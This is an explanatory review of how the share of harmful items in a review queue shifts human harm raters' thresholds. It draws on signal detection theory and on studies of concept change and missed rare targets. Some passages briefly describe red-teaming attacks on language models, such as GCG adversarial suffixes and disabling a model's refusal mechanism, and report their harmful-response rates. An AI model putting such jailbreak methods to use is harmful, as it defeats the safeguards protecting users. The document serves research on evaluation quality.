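# How the frequency of harmful content affects human judgments of harm

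## Thresholds, base rates and the people who rate harm

A harm rater judges whether a text, an image or the output of an AI model is harmful under some policy or instruction. Harm raters work through review queues, and the share of harmful items in a queue is its prevalence, or base rate. Prevalence can range from most of the items in a queue to one harmful item for every hundred harmless ones. Psychologists have long known that prevalence affects people who search for rare things, such as tumours in medical images or weapons in luggage. Whether it also affects harm raters, and in which direction, matters to anyone who relies on their labels, which now includes social media platforms and the companies that build AI models.

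*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) gives "Bro you better apologize, you messed with wrong people" as an example of a comment that Google's raters judged to break none of the company's policies. The wording is paraphrased to protect the writer's privacy. One rater might see this comment in a queue where every second comment is a threat of violence, while another sees it after two hours of jokes and birthday greetings. There is a respectable argument, based on simple arithmetic, that they should label it differently, even though the words and the written policy are the same.

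### Who rates harm, and why their queues change

The best-known harm raters are platform moderators. Thomas and colleagues describe how moderators at Google label the comments that train automatic filters, sort through user reports and decide appeals. AI developers employ annotators to label examples from which a model or a filter learns what to avoid. They also need people to judge the results of red-teaming, which means attacking an AI model on purpose to see whether it will produce something harmful. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two native speakers each of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin followed written guidelines to score the models' responses on three yes-or-no questions. Other teams are less formal. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, describes one practitioner who hired crowd workers and others who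 turned to students or collaborators, with no common standard for choosing them. Some raters only compare answers and never have to call one harmful. For *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, three crowd workers looked at each pair of model answers and picked the more harmless one or declared a tie.

None of these people controls the mix of items in the queue, which can change quickly. Better filters can raise or lower the harmful share. Thomas and colleagues ran a language model alongside the raters of a live Google queue of user reports, about 90% of which turned out to be harmless. If the model had dismissed the reports it considered clearly harmless, while passing on 95.1% of the real violations, the raters would have had 41.5% fewer reports to read, and the harmful share would have risen from about 10% to about 16%. A filter that removes clear violations lowers that share. In a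 simulated queue that was half harassment, the same kind of model could identify 48.8% of the harassing comments with about 95% precision. Removing the comments it flagged would leave a queue that was roughly one-third harassment, most of it presumably less obvious.

Meta (2026) announced in March that AI systems would take over repetitive reviews over the next few years, while people kept the most complex and consequential decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that by June the company planned to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for some content formats before the end of the year. The remaining reviewers will probably see few easy items.

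How much harmful content annotators of training data see depends on how the sample was drawn. Abusive content may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of what people post, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), so dataset builders search for it with keywords or in particular communities. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes a content filter built at OpenAI. In a random sample, 3.4% of items carried at least one undesired label, compared with about 40% when an algorithm selected the items likely to be most useful for training.

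The frequency of harmful content varies at least as much for red-team scorers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks on the same two models. With GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request, 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's were harmful according to the human labels. With the other attack, which disables a model's internal mechanism for refusing, automatic evaluators judged most responses harmful. A person who scored both batches would go from seeing about one harmful response in twenty to seeing a majority. The frequency also changes, but gradually, when a developer fixes a model's weaknesses and sends each new version to the same scorers.

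### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe what a rater does in such a queue. It dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when its early uses included radar. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), an account of fairness work at a large technology company, applies it to people who label posts as bullying. In this model, the rater reads a post and combines the evidence for and against a violation into a single quantity, roughly the post's apparent harm. If that quantity exceeds a certain level, called the threshold or criterion, the rater answers "harmful". The threshold is part of a model of behaviour, and raters aren't expected to be able to state it as a number.

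Plotted by apparent harm, the harmless items in the queue form one bell curve and the harmful items form another further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless messages look nasty and some harmful ones look mild. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"). At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the rater is guessing. The threshold is a vertical line on the same axis. Harmful items to the right of the line are hits and those to the left are misses, while harmless items to the right are false alarms. Borderline items are close to the line, where a small shift changes the answer.

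Lowering the threshold moves the line to the left, which produces more hits but also more false alarms. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms. Automatic judges have thresholds too. In one comparison by Wan and colleagues, a language model scored each response for harm from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a successful attack gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s in the same set of scores gave 1.3%.

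A person's threshold is invisible, but one can work it out from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two peaks. A rater with a positive c is conservative, meaning they want more evidence before calling something harmful, and a rater with a negative c is liberal.

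### The threshold that makes the fewest mistakes

Where should the line go? Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the position that produces the largest share of correct answers when the curves are equally wide and both kinds of error are equally bad. With p for the prevalence, it is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d'

At any point x on the axis, the evidence is e^(x·d') times as likely to come from a harmful item as from a harmless one. The rater knows before reading an item that harmless items outnumber harmful ones by (1 − p) to p. "Harmful" is therefore more likely to be correct only when e^(x·d') is greater than (1 − p)/p. The threshold is the point where the two are equal, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

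Suppose d' is 2. In a queue where half the items are harmful, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint, c = 0. The rater catches 84% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. In a queue where a tenth of the items are harmful, there are nine harmless items for each harmful one, so the evidence has to favour harm by nine to one, and c = ln(9)/2, or about 1.10. Hits fall to 46% and false alarms to 2%. For every 1,000 items, the numbers look like this:

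| Queue | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful | 0 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 84% |
| 100 harmful | 0 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 84% |
| 100 harmful | 1.10 | 46 | 54 | 16 | 93% |

In the sparse queue, moving the threshold cuts total mistakes from 159 to 70. The rater wrongly flags 127 fewer harmless messages but misses 38 more harmful ones, which raises the miss rate from 16% to 54%. The 93% is also only slightly better than the 90% that somebody would score by answering "harmless" to everything. If the message about apologizing lies half a standard deviation above the midpoint, the rater in the busy queue should call it harmful and the rater in the sparse queue should call it harmless, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

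The choice of threshold affects users as well as the accuracy score. Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu (2021) warn in *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* that when toxic content is rare, a low threshold can produce false positives that outnumber the true ones by orders of magnitude. At a prevalence of 1%, the rater in the example would flag about 157 harmless items for every 8 harmful ones if the threshold stayed at the midpoint. People whose harmless posts are removed as a result can reasonably complain.

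The formula is optimal only for a particular goal, as Maniscalco and colleagues stress. If the two errors are not equally bad, the best threshold has an extra term, ln(Q)/d', where Q is the badness of a false alarm divided by the badness of a miss. If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongly flagged joke, the extra term cancels the effect of a 10% prevalence, and the threshold returns to the midpoint. A platform that cares enough about misses can therefore justify the same threshold in both queues, but only by weighting a miss differently in each, which would be odd.

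*Fairness On The Ground* gives a medical example in which an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, so the best rule is to treat anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. The rule is the same for women, 26% of whom have the disease in the example, and for men, 22% of whom do. The doctor acts at the same probability for both groups, but where harm is rarer, it takes stronger evidence to reach that probability. Someone who asks for "the same threshold" could therefore mean the same probability or the same strength of evidence, and needs to say which.

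Which one is right for a message probably depends on what the rater is unsure about. If the rater doubts whether the sender is serious, the surrounding items are evidence. For example, a message from the middle of a violent feud is more likely to be a threat than one from a gaming forum. If the rater knows what the sender meant and is unsure only whether the rule covers it, the number of worse messages in the queue is irrelevant. Letting it affect the rating would mean treating two people who wrote the same thing differently because of what other people wrote. Platforms promise not to do this. Meta stated in its announcement that its Community Standards were not changing as AI took over more of the reviewing, and when employees complained about the results, it replied that everyone on its platforms was subject to the same rules (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely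 Broken*). A threshold that shifts with prevalence can break that promise even if it improves measured accuracy.

People do not reliably follow the formula. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), which roughly matches the formula. It also describes experiments in which people put more borderline items in a category once its clear members become rare (prevalence-induced concept change), which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

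### Three changes that look alike

If a platform's raters start missing more harmful messages than they did last month, their threshold for calling a message harmful may have risen, in which case they will also have fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity may instead have dropped, because they are tired or because a new policy is hard to apply, and false alarms may then have risen along with the misses. It is also possible that the raters are judging messages as they did before, and the queue now holds more of the difficult items.

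Overall accuracy combines the ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones with the readiness to call a case harmful. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on AI systems that decide whether damaged buildings are safe to enter, points out that on a test with many dangerous buildings, a greater readiness to answer "dangerous" can raise accuracy while the ability to tell the buildings apart stays the same or gets worse. Looking at hits and false alarms separately, as d' and c do, avoids this confusion but does not correct for a change in the mix of cases, which is a bigger problem for anyone who studies review queues.

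*Fairness On The Ground* explains why. Most posts are obviously fine ("Happy birthday!") and no rater gets them wrong, but they still count in the denominator of the false-alarm rate. A rater who catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 20 out of 100 borderline harmless ones has d' = 1.68 and c = 0. If 900 birthday greetings are added to the queue and the rater correctly passes them all, the false-alarm rate drops from 20% to 2%, which gives d' = 2.90 and c = 0.61. The rater now appears much more perceptive and also more lenient, even though their answers to the original messages haven't changed. Similarly, bad actors who flood a platform with obvious harassment will lower its measured miss rate, because obvious harassment is easy to catch.

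The mix of content may also affect how much raters appear to agree. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), agreement on the harmfulness of model outputs ranged from 0.53 for one model to 0.82 for another, where 1 is perfect agreement. This could be because some models produce more borderline answers than others, but the figures alone are not enough to establish this.

Part of the difficulty is the two-curve model. If a queue contains obvious violations, obvious non-violations and a cluster of ambiguous posts, its distribution has three peaks. *Fairness On The Ground* acknowledges that fitting two curves to it gives wrong estimates of the threshold. A low d' is also ambiguous, because either the items are hard or the rater is careless. The clearest evidence that a threshold has moved is therefore the comparison from the beginning, with the same message in two different queues.

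### Whose label counts as correct

Counting hits and misses requires knowing which items are harmful. In a luggage study, the experimenter knows which bag holds a knife because he or she put it there. For a rude message there is often no such fact, and the "truth" is a label that someone chose. At the company in *Fairness On The Ground*, an expert in the written policy decides the label. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the paper's first author labelled 1,040 responses under a guideline that her own research team had developed. Under that guideline, instructions for a weapon counted as harmful even if they would not work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do damage. Another team could reasonably have decided otherwise, and Wan and colleagues present the labels as one explicit reference rather than as ground truth.

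Professional labels are also open to dispute. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 100 comments on which their language model disagreed with Google's raters about hate speech. The researchers, who were not policy experts, sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the raters in 43%, and lacked the context to decide the rest. Sheth and colleagues add that the threshold for toxicity depends on culture, and that dataset creators usually settle disagreements by a vote of a few annotators without examining why they disagreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that harm ratings also varied with wording, by as much as 100 points between prompts with the same meaning.

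The choice of reference can reverse the diagnosis. Suppose a rater flags 95 of 100 plainly harmful messages, 50 of 100 borderline ones and 5 of 100 plainly harmless ones. If the reference counts the borderline messages as harmful, the rater has missed half of them, and c is +0.52, which is conservative. If it counts them as harmless, the same 50 flags are false alarms, and c is −0.52, which is liberal. In both cases d' is 2.24. Researchers can test whether a rater's threshold has moved without choosing a reference, by checking whether the rater now judges the same messages differently. But to say that the threshold has become too high or too low, they have to choose a reference and defend it.

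## The case that raters call more things harmful when harm becomes rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments that provide the main evidence that people lower their threshold as clear cases become rare. Lowering it goes against the formula for the best threshold.

Whether it is a mistake to broaden a category as its examples become rare depends on the category. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who finds few yellow bananas and sensibly accepts speckled ones as ripe. But a police officer who finds few violent crimes should not start treating jaywalking as assault. Rating harm under a fixed policy is more like the police officer's job. If raters behave as the participants did, they will flag milder messages they used to pass once a filter removes the worst ones, and the queue will look less improved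 than it is.

### Coloured dots

In the first experiment, participants judged whether dots were blue, a judgment with no moral content. Twenty-one Harvard students each judged 1,000 dots, and the researchers excluded a 22nd who had a minor medical problem during the session. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the participant then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, the share of dots from the bluer half of that range stayed at 50%. For the other, it was 50% for the first 200 dots, dropped to 40%, 28% and 16% over the next 150, and stayed at 6% for the last 650. Participants knew that the number of blue dots might vary, but they never learned whether an answer was correct.

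Levari and colleagues then compared how often participants called each shade blue in the first 200 dots and in the last 200. Plotting these rates against colour gives an S-shaped curve, low for the purplest dots and high for the bluest. In the stable group the early and late curves were almost identical, so practice and boredom alone did not move the threshold. In the other group the late curve lay closer to the purple end, because participants were now calling dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start.

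The statistical test was whether the relation between colour and answer changed over time more in one group than in the other. It did, with a coefficient of 12.50 (95% interval 8.85 to 16.09). A later rerun gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a purplish dot that 19% of the young participants called blue in the first 200 trials and 73% called blue in the last 200, after blue dots had become rare. If the whole group is treated as a single rater, the threshold fell by about 1.5 standard deviations. For a rater with a d' of 2, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 6% should instead raise the best threshold by about 1.4 standard deviations.

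Levari and colleagues compared participants' answers to the same shades at different times. They did not calculate d' or c for their own data, because they saw no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. Participants had clearly changed their minds about what counts as blue, even if one can argue about what the word ought to mean.

### Attempts to remove the effect

In Study 2, with 39 students, the researchers told the decreasing group in advance that blue dots would become less common. The threshold still shifted, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on participants failing to notice the change.

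Participants may also have shifted their threshold because they had no reason to keep it fixed. In Study 3, 91 students in four groups each judged 800 dots. Prevalence stayed at 50% in one group and fell to 6% in the other three. Of those three, the first got the usual instructions, the second was also told to try to give a dot the same answer if it appeared again, and the third was told the same and offered a $10 bonus that would go to the five most consistent participants. The coefficients compared each group's shift with that of the stable group, with zero meaning no additional shift. They were 21.98 with the usual instructions, 27.84 with the added instruction, and 15.34 with the added instruction and the bonus.

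The bonus therefore shrank the effect without removing it. People did shift even when "instructed and paid" to resist, as Levari and colleagues emphasize, but the coefficient was 30% lower with the bonus than with no instruction, and the bonus was only a small chance of winning $10. A larger incentive might reduce the effect further. The instruction alone seems to have strengthened the effect, and the difference from the uninstructed group was statistically significant. Groups of about 23 people are too small to conclude that asking for consistency backfires, but there is no sign that it helps.

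Study 4 (37 students) compared the gradual decline with a sudden one, in which prevalence dropped from 50% to 6% right after dot 200. The coefficients were nearly the same (15.92 and 15.26). If this holds for harm raters, a platform could not prevent the shift in their judgments by phasing in a new filter slowly.

Study 5 (22 students) reversed the schedule, raising the frequency of blue from 6% to 50%, and participants became less likely to call the middle shades blue. By analogy, a red-team scorer who moves from an attack that rarely works to one that usually works would start to pass borderline responses they had previously counted as harmful.

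### Threatening faces and unethical experiments

Study 6 was more relevant to harm than the studies of colored dots, because it asked 48 students whether the person in a picture was a threat. The researchers took computer-generated faces that people in earlier research had rated as the most and least threatening, and blended them into a series of 60. Each student judged 800 faces, again shown for half a second each, and the share of threatening faces in the decreasing group fell from 50% to 6%, as the share of blue dots had. By the end, the decreasing group was calling faces threatening that it had judged harmless at the beginning (coefficient 4.84, interval 3.12 to 6.53), but the stable group was not.

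Study 7 most resembles a review queue. Eighty-four students played members of an Institutional Review Board, the committee that decides whether an American university may carry out a study on people. They read 240 short research proposals, averaging about 25 words, and pressed "approve" or "reject" with no time limit.

Nobody can measure how unethical a proposal is the way they can measure how blue a dot is, so Levari and colleagues relied on ratings. They wrote 381 proposals and recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person was paid $1 to rate 76 proposals on a scale from 1 (the experiment should definitely not be allowed) to 7 (it definitely should). Fifteen of the proposals went to everyone as a check on agreement, which was high (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.85). Proposals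 with an average rating above 6 counted as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and those at 4 or below as unethical. The researchers kept the proposals in each class that raters disagreed about least, which left 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical.

In a typical ethical proposal, participants list cities they would like to visit. In an unethical one, they lick frozen human faeces and then receive mouthwash. In an ambiguous one, the experimenter hands out a plant as a natural remedy for itching, but "in reality, it will cause itching."

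The stable group saw proposals of which a third were unethical throughout. The decreasing group saw the same share in its first 96 proposals, but the share then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. Levari and colleagues compared each group's first 48 decisions with its last 48. The decreasing group rejected more ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning (coefficient 5.10, interval 3.09 to 7.10), while the stable group was as likely to reject them at the end as at the beginning.

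In the 2020 rerun, the share of young adults who rejected a proposal with one particular middling rating rose from 33% to 50%. By the same rough calculation used for the dots, the threshold fell by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a much smaller shift. A platform would still notice it, because raters would take down 17 more of every 100 similarly borderline messages than before.

Most of the extra rejections were also mistakes by the standard that Levari and colleagues had set. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the online raters' average rating for every proposal in the ambiguous class leaned towards allowing it.

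### From student ethics boards to review queues

Study 7 resembled a harm rater's work in that participants gave yes-or-no answers about a long sequence of short texts, and the share of bad items fell sharply. The final share, about 4%, is close to the harmful share that Wan and colleagues found among model responses to one of their red-team attacks. But the experiment differed from a rater's work in ways that could greatly change how much of the effect appears among raters.

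The most obvious worry is that all 342 people in the seven analyses were Harvard students, most of them around 20. Each made hundreds of judgments, so the average shift within these groups is fairly well established, but how much it varies between people is much less clear. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants in their initial threshold and in how it drifted, but not in how strongly their answers depended on colour or ethicality. That omission tends to make results look more precise than they are. In Study 7, the model also treated any two proposals with the same average rating as interchangeable.

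The students had no written policy either. They decided what should be allowed by their own sense of right and wrong, while a harm rater has a guideline. This should keep the rater's threshold steady where the guideline gives a clear answer, but it often doesn't for borderline items. For example, a rule that fake news counts as harmful only if it could plausibly do damage leaves the rater to decide what is plausible, and that decision has its own threshold. Study 3 is not a fair test of a written policy, because participants were told to keep their threshold steady but not where to set it.

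The students also received no feedback, which many raters get from gold items, audits or successful appeals. This is probably the most important difference, because feedback can reverse the effect, as *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells in peripheral blood* notes in its review of earlier experiments.

Levari and colleagues call the average rating of a proposal its "objective ethicality", though they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. To show that a threshold has moved, they only need early and late proposals with the same rating to be about equally objectionable, so the label matters less than how they selected the proposals. They kept the ones with the least disagreement, and so ended up with proposals that nearly everyone found middling. Much borderline content online is different, because one group of readers finds it vile and another finds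 it funny. The average rating may be the same, but a rater from either group might not hesitate over it, in which case a modest shift in the threshold would not change that rater's judgment.

The decreasing group's schedule works out at 47 unethical proposals over the whole session, leaving 193 places for others. There were 193 ethical and ambiguous proposals available, so it seems that nobody read the same proposal twice, and that harmless proposals replaced the unethical ones while ambiguous ones stayed at about a third of the total. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing fewer unethical proposals from the effect of seeing more harmless ones. A filter that deletes clear violations works somewhat differently, because it raises the shares of both borderline and harmless messages. It is also unclear whether the students' concept of "unethical" had changed or whether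 they were only comparing each proposal with the last few.

Sean Devine, who has run several follow-up experiments, warned in an interview for *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) that these are laboratory studies of rapid, consecutive decisions. In real life, he said, prevalence changes slowly and the stakes are high. Harm raters are somewhere in between. They make quick decisions in long sequences, but over months, and somebody may lose an account as a result.

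### Later experiments and replications

There is some evidence that slower decisions weaken the effect. In the original experiments, dots came about 0.85 seconds apart and proposals about 5 seconds apart, and the proposals produced the smallest shift. In a 2020 rerun, Devine and colleagues gave both tasks to 60 young adults and 60 people aged 60 or over. The older group shifted less than the young adults on the dots (17.44 against 25.74) and did not shift significantly on the proposals (0.21, p = 0.13), while the young adults did (1.19). The older participants also took about 0.2 seconds longer per dot and 2.4 seconds longer per proposal, and they were more inclined to repeat their previous answers on the dots.

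Devine and colleagues could not tell whether the extra time itself protected the older group or whether that group was trying harder to be accurate. The difference matters to anyone who employs raters, because careful professionals may be largely immune if effort is what protects them, but raters with a quota of several hundred comments an hour probably are not if only the extra time helps. Levari worked on the rerun, so it is not a fully independent replication.

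Confidence may matter as well. Ammalainen and Eppinger (2026), in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, asked 81 people to sort fictional characters into two kinds, one of which became rare for half the participants. People who were more confident before the change made fewer false alarms after it. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to hope that raters who know a policy well will be steadier than students who are still forming their judgments during the task.

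*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* is the later study closest to harm in its subject matter. As clear symptoms of mental illness became rarer, participants began to count milder symptoms as illness. The effects were small, roughly as one would expect from the gap between the results for dots and proposals.

The most thorough attempt at an independent replication concerns body size. Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments About Body Size*, had 419 young women judge online whether computer-generated female bodies were overweight. For about half of them, thin bodies rose from 50% to 94% of the images, and these women became more likely to call average bodies overweight (coefficient 3.85), but not their own bodies. Transparent Replications (2024), a project that repeats recent psychology studies, ran the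 experiment again with 201 women. The coefficient was only 0.53 and not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

The replicators blamed a flaw in the design, which they had copied faithfully. It counted every body with a body mass index above 19.79 as "overweight", although people only began to disagree at about 23. The truly ambiguous bodies were therefore among those that became rare. In the last 200 trials, a woman in the changing group had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the body with an index of 23.35 at all. The table gives the percentage of "overweight" answers in those trials for the five most ambiguous bodies:

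| Body mass index | Original: more thin bodies | Original: stable | Replication: more thin bodies | Replication: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.35 | 25% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 25.37 | 28% | 22% | 34% | 25% |
| 27.37 | 44% | 35% | 43% | 36% |
| 29.57 | 54% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
| 31.84 | 61% | 57% | 60% | 59% |

All ten comparisons go in the predicted direction. However, each percentage for the women who saw more thin bodies is based on 35 to 96 judgments, out of tens of thousands.

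Three of the original researchers, Devine, Germain and Eppinger, argue in a reply also published by Transparent Replications that the replication supports their finding. They calculate an 87% chance that the effect is positive, and when they pool the two samples, the coefficient is a significant 2.49. Neither figure adds much, because the 87% restates the non-significant result and two-thirds of the women in the pooled sample come from the original study. The researchers also present a Bayes factor of 11.72 (a measure of how strongly data support one hypothesis over another) as strong evidence that the effect is not zero. Judging by their code, the number appears to support an effect of zero instead, although the very broad range of effects they allowed for in advance exaggerates that support. The replication is best treated as weak evidence in either direction, which is roughly how the replicators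 describe it.

The effect also occurs in men's judgments of male bodies, but apparently not for every category. Devine, Germain and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*, found that 164 young men increasingly judged average male bodies to be non-muscular as muscular ones became more common, but their judgments of who was overweight did not change. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, instead summarize the research as showing a shift in judgments of women's bodies but not of men's, and suggest that the effect may depend on social expectations. Because the effect appears to vary by category, a platform could not assume that it would be equally strong for threats, slurs and medical misinformation.

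Albrecht and Spektor also write that nobody has systematically tested what happens when a socially undesirable category becomes rare. This seems too strong, because threatening faces and unethical experiments are both undesirable. But comparing a rare desirable category with a rare undesirable one in the same task would be useful, because harm raters nearly always look for the undesirable kind.

The original dots experiment has had at least one failed replication. In March 2026 the psychologist Lukas Röseler wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that nominates the 2018 paper for replication, that he had reproduced Study 1. A student he supervised had then repeated the experiment with online participants and did not find the effect. Röseler gives no sample size, and colours vary between home screens, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the failure. He was looking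 for partners to run further replications, ideally in a laboratory.

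## The case that raters miss more harm when harm becomes rare

In studies of people who search for targets such as weapons or tumours, searchers want more evidence before they report a target as targets become rarer, so they miss a larger share. The formula for the best threshold also gives a higher threshold when targets are rarer, and far more experiments support this shift than the opposite one. If harm raters behave like these searchers, then once a filter has removed the worst messages, they will start to pass violations they used to catch.

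### Weapons in luggage

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In their 2005 study of simulated baggage screening, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. At a prevalence of 10%, they missed 16%. In 1,000 bags, participants would miss fewer targets in total at 1% prevalence (3 of 10) than at 50% (35 of 500), but each target would be about four times as likely to get through.

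Participants made almost no false alarms in that task, which made it hard to tell whether their threshold for reporting a target had risen or they had become worse at searching. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues used more complex bags, which produced false alarms. Misses rose again when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because participants' threshold rose.

Some of the misses may have happened because people got used to pressing "absent" after hundreds of empty bags and pressed it before they could stop themselves. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), participants who could correct their last answer often caught their own mistakes. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still frequently missed some types of rare target when they could correct themselves, so adding an undo button to a moderation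 tool might not be enough to solve the problem.

Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and hasty key presses are an unlikely explanation there too. Screening in North America finds three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped mammograms that showed cancer into radiologists' normal work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% of the same cases in a session where cancer was common, as WBUR reported in *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011). Radiologists know from experience that cancer is rare in a clinic, and a moderator a few months into the job presumably knows in the same way roughly how often a message in the queue is harmful.

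The frequency of each kind of target may matter as well as the overall prevalence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about airport security in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a rater whose queue is full of insults could be badly prepared for the one message in a thousand that recruits for a terrorist group, even though harm as a whole is common there.

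### Giving up the search

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains these results with two thresholds. A person who searches a bag looks at one object after another. An identification threshold determines how much an object has to look like a weapon before the person reports it. A quitting threshold determines how long the person keeps looking without finding a weapon before answering "no weapon". When weapons are rare, people demand more evidence about each object and also give up sooner.

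The argument for a separate quitting threshold is based on response times. When Wolfe and Van Wert varied how often targets appeared, the time people took to answer "absent" changed, but the time they took to report a target did not. If people were just hurrying when targets were rare, both answers should have become faster.

For a short message, only the identification threshold, c in the two-curve model, matters much. The rater can see the whole message at once and only has to decide whether it is, for example, a threat. However, a rater who skims three lines may also be giving up early.

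Both thresholds matter when a rater reviews an hour of video or a transcript of an AI agent working through hundreds of steps. A rater who has found nothing in the last fifty transcripts may stop reading before the harmful passage. Studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that radiologists never looked directly at the area around more than one-third of the cancers they missed. Reminding raters to apply the policy more strictly would not prevent such misses, because they never compare the passage with the policy.

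### The 2026 meta-analysis

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 effects from 29 publications on visual search. Each effect was the difference between people's performance when 1–30% of the displays contained a target and their performance when 40–60% did.

The average shift in the threshold was g = −1.80 (95% interval −2.14 to −1.46). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, in this case the standard deviation across people. The minus sign means that people had a higher threshold when targets were rare. If individual thresholds follow a bell curve, about 96% of people in the low-prevalence condition had a higher threshold than the average person in the other condition. This g is not comparable with the shift of 1.5 standard deviations for the coloured dots, because that shift was measured along the axis of evidence.

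Sensitivity did not reliably change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The threshold shifted by roughly another half a standard deviation for every additional ten percentage points that prevalence dropped. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after each answer whether they were right.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). The two groups may still be affected differently, but this result is no evidence that training protects people.

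The size of the average shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely reason. Either way, the most precise studies found the smallest shifts, so −1.80 is probably larger than the shift a large, careful experiment would find. Caruso and colleagues also identified about 140 eligible effects but could analyse fewer than half of them, because the original papers did not report enough data. The missing effects would have to include many contrary results to reverse the direction of the average. They expect 95% of future studies to find a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, a range that is entirely negative but includes shifts too small to matter much.

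Some studies did not find this effect. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, did not find more misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggested that their task may have been too easy. Zhang, Hung and colleagues, in *Hip fracture or not?*, found the opposite effect when non-experts judged whether a hip was broken.

The bigger problem with applying these experiments to harm raters is that participants judged medical images, luggage, everyday objects, shapes and letters. Nobody had to decide what a sentence meant or whether a rule covered it. Every comparison also started from a prevalence of around 50%, and most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%. That drop is close to what a red-team scorer sees when moving from an attack that usually works to one that works one time in twenty, but it is very different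 from the change in the Google queue, where a filter would have raised the harmful share from about 10% to about 16%.

### Blood cells, one at a time

Most harm raters judge one item at a time, so an experiment without searching is closer to their work. In *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*, Trueblood and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of single white blood cells and asked whether each was a "blast", an abnormal cell associated with acute leukaemia. Three specialists had labelled the 300 pictures, half of which showed blasts.

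In one experiment, 57 students practised with feedback and then judged 160 cells, half of them blasts. Each student then judged another 960 cells, of which either 10% or 90% were blasts. In a second experiment, 39 students alternated between blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. The researchers told participants the proportion of blasts before every block and gave no feedback after practice.

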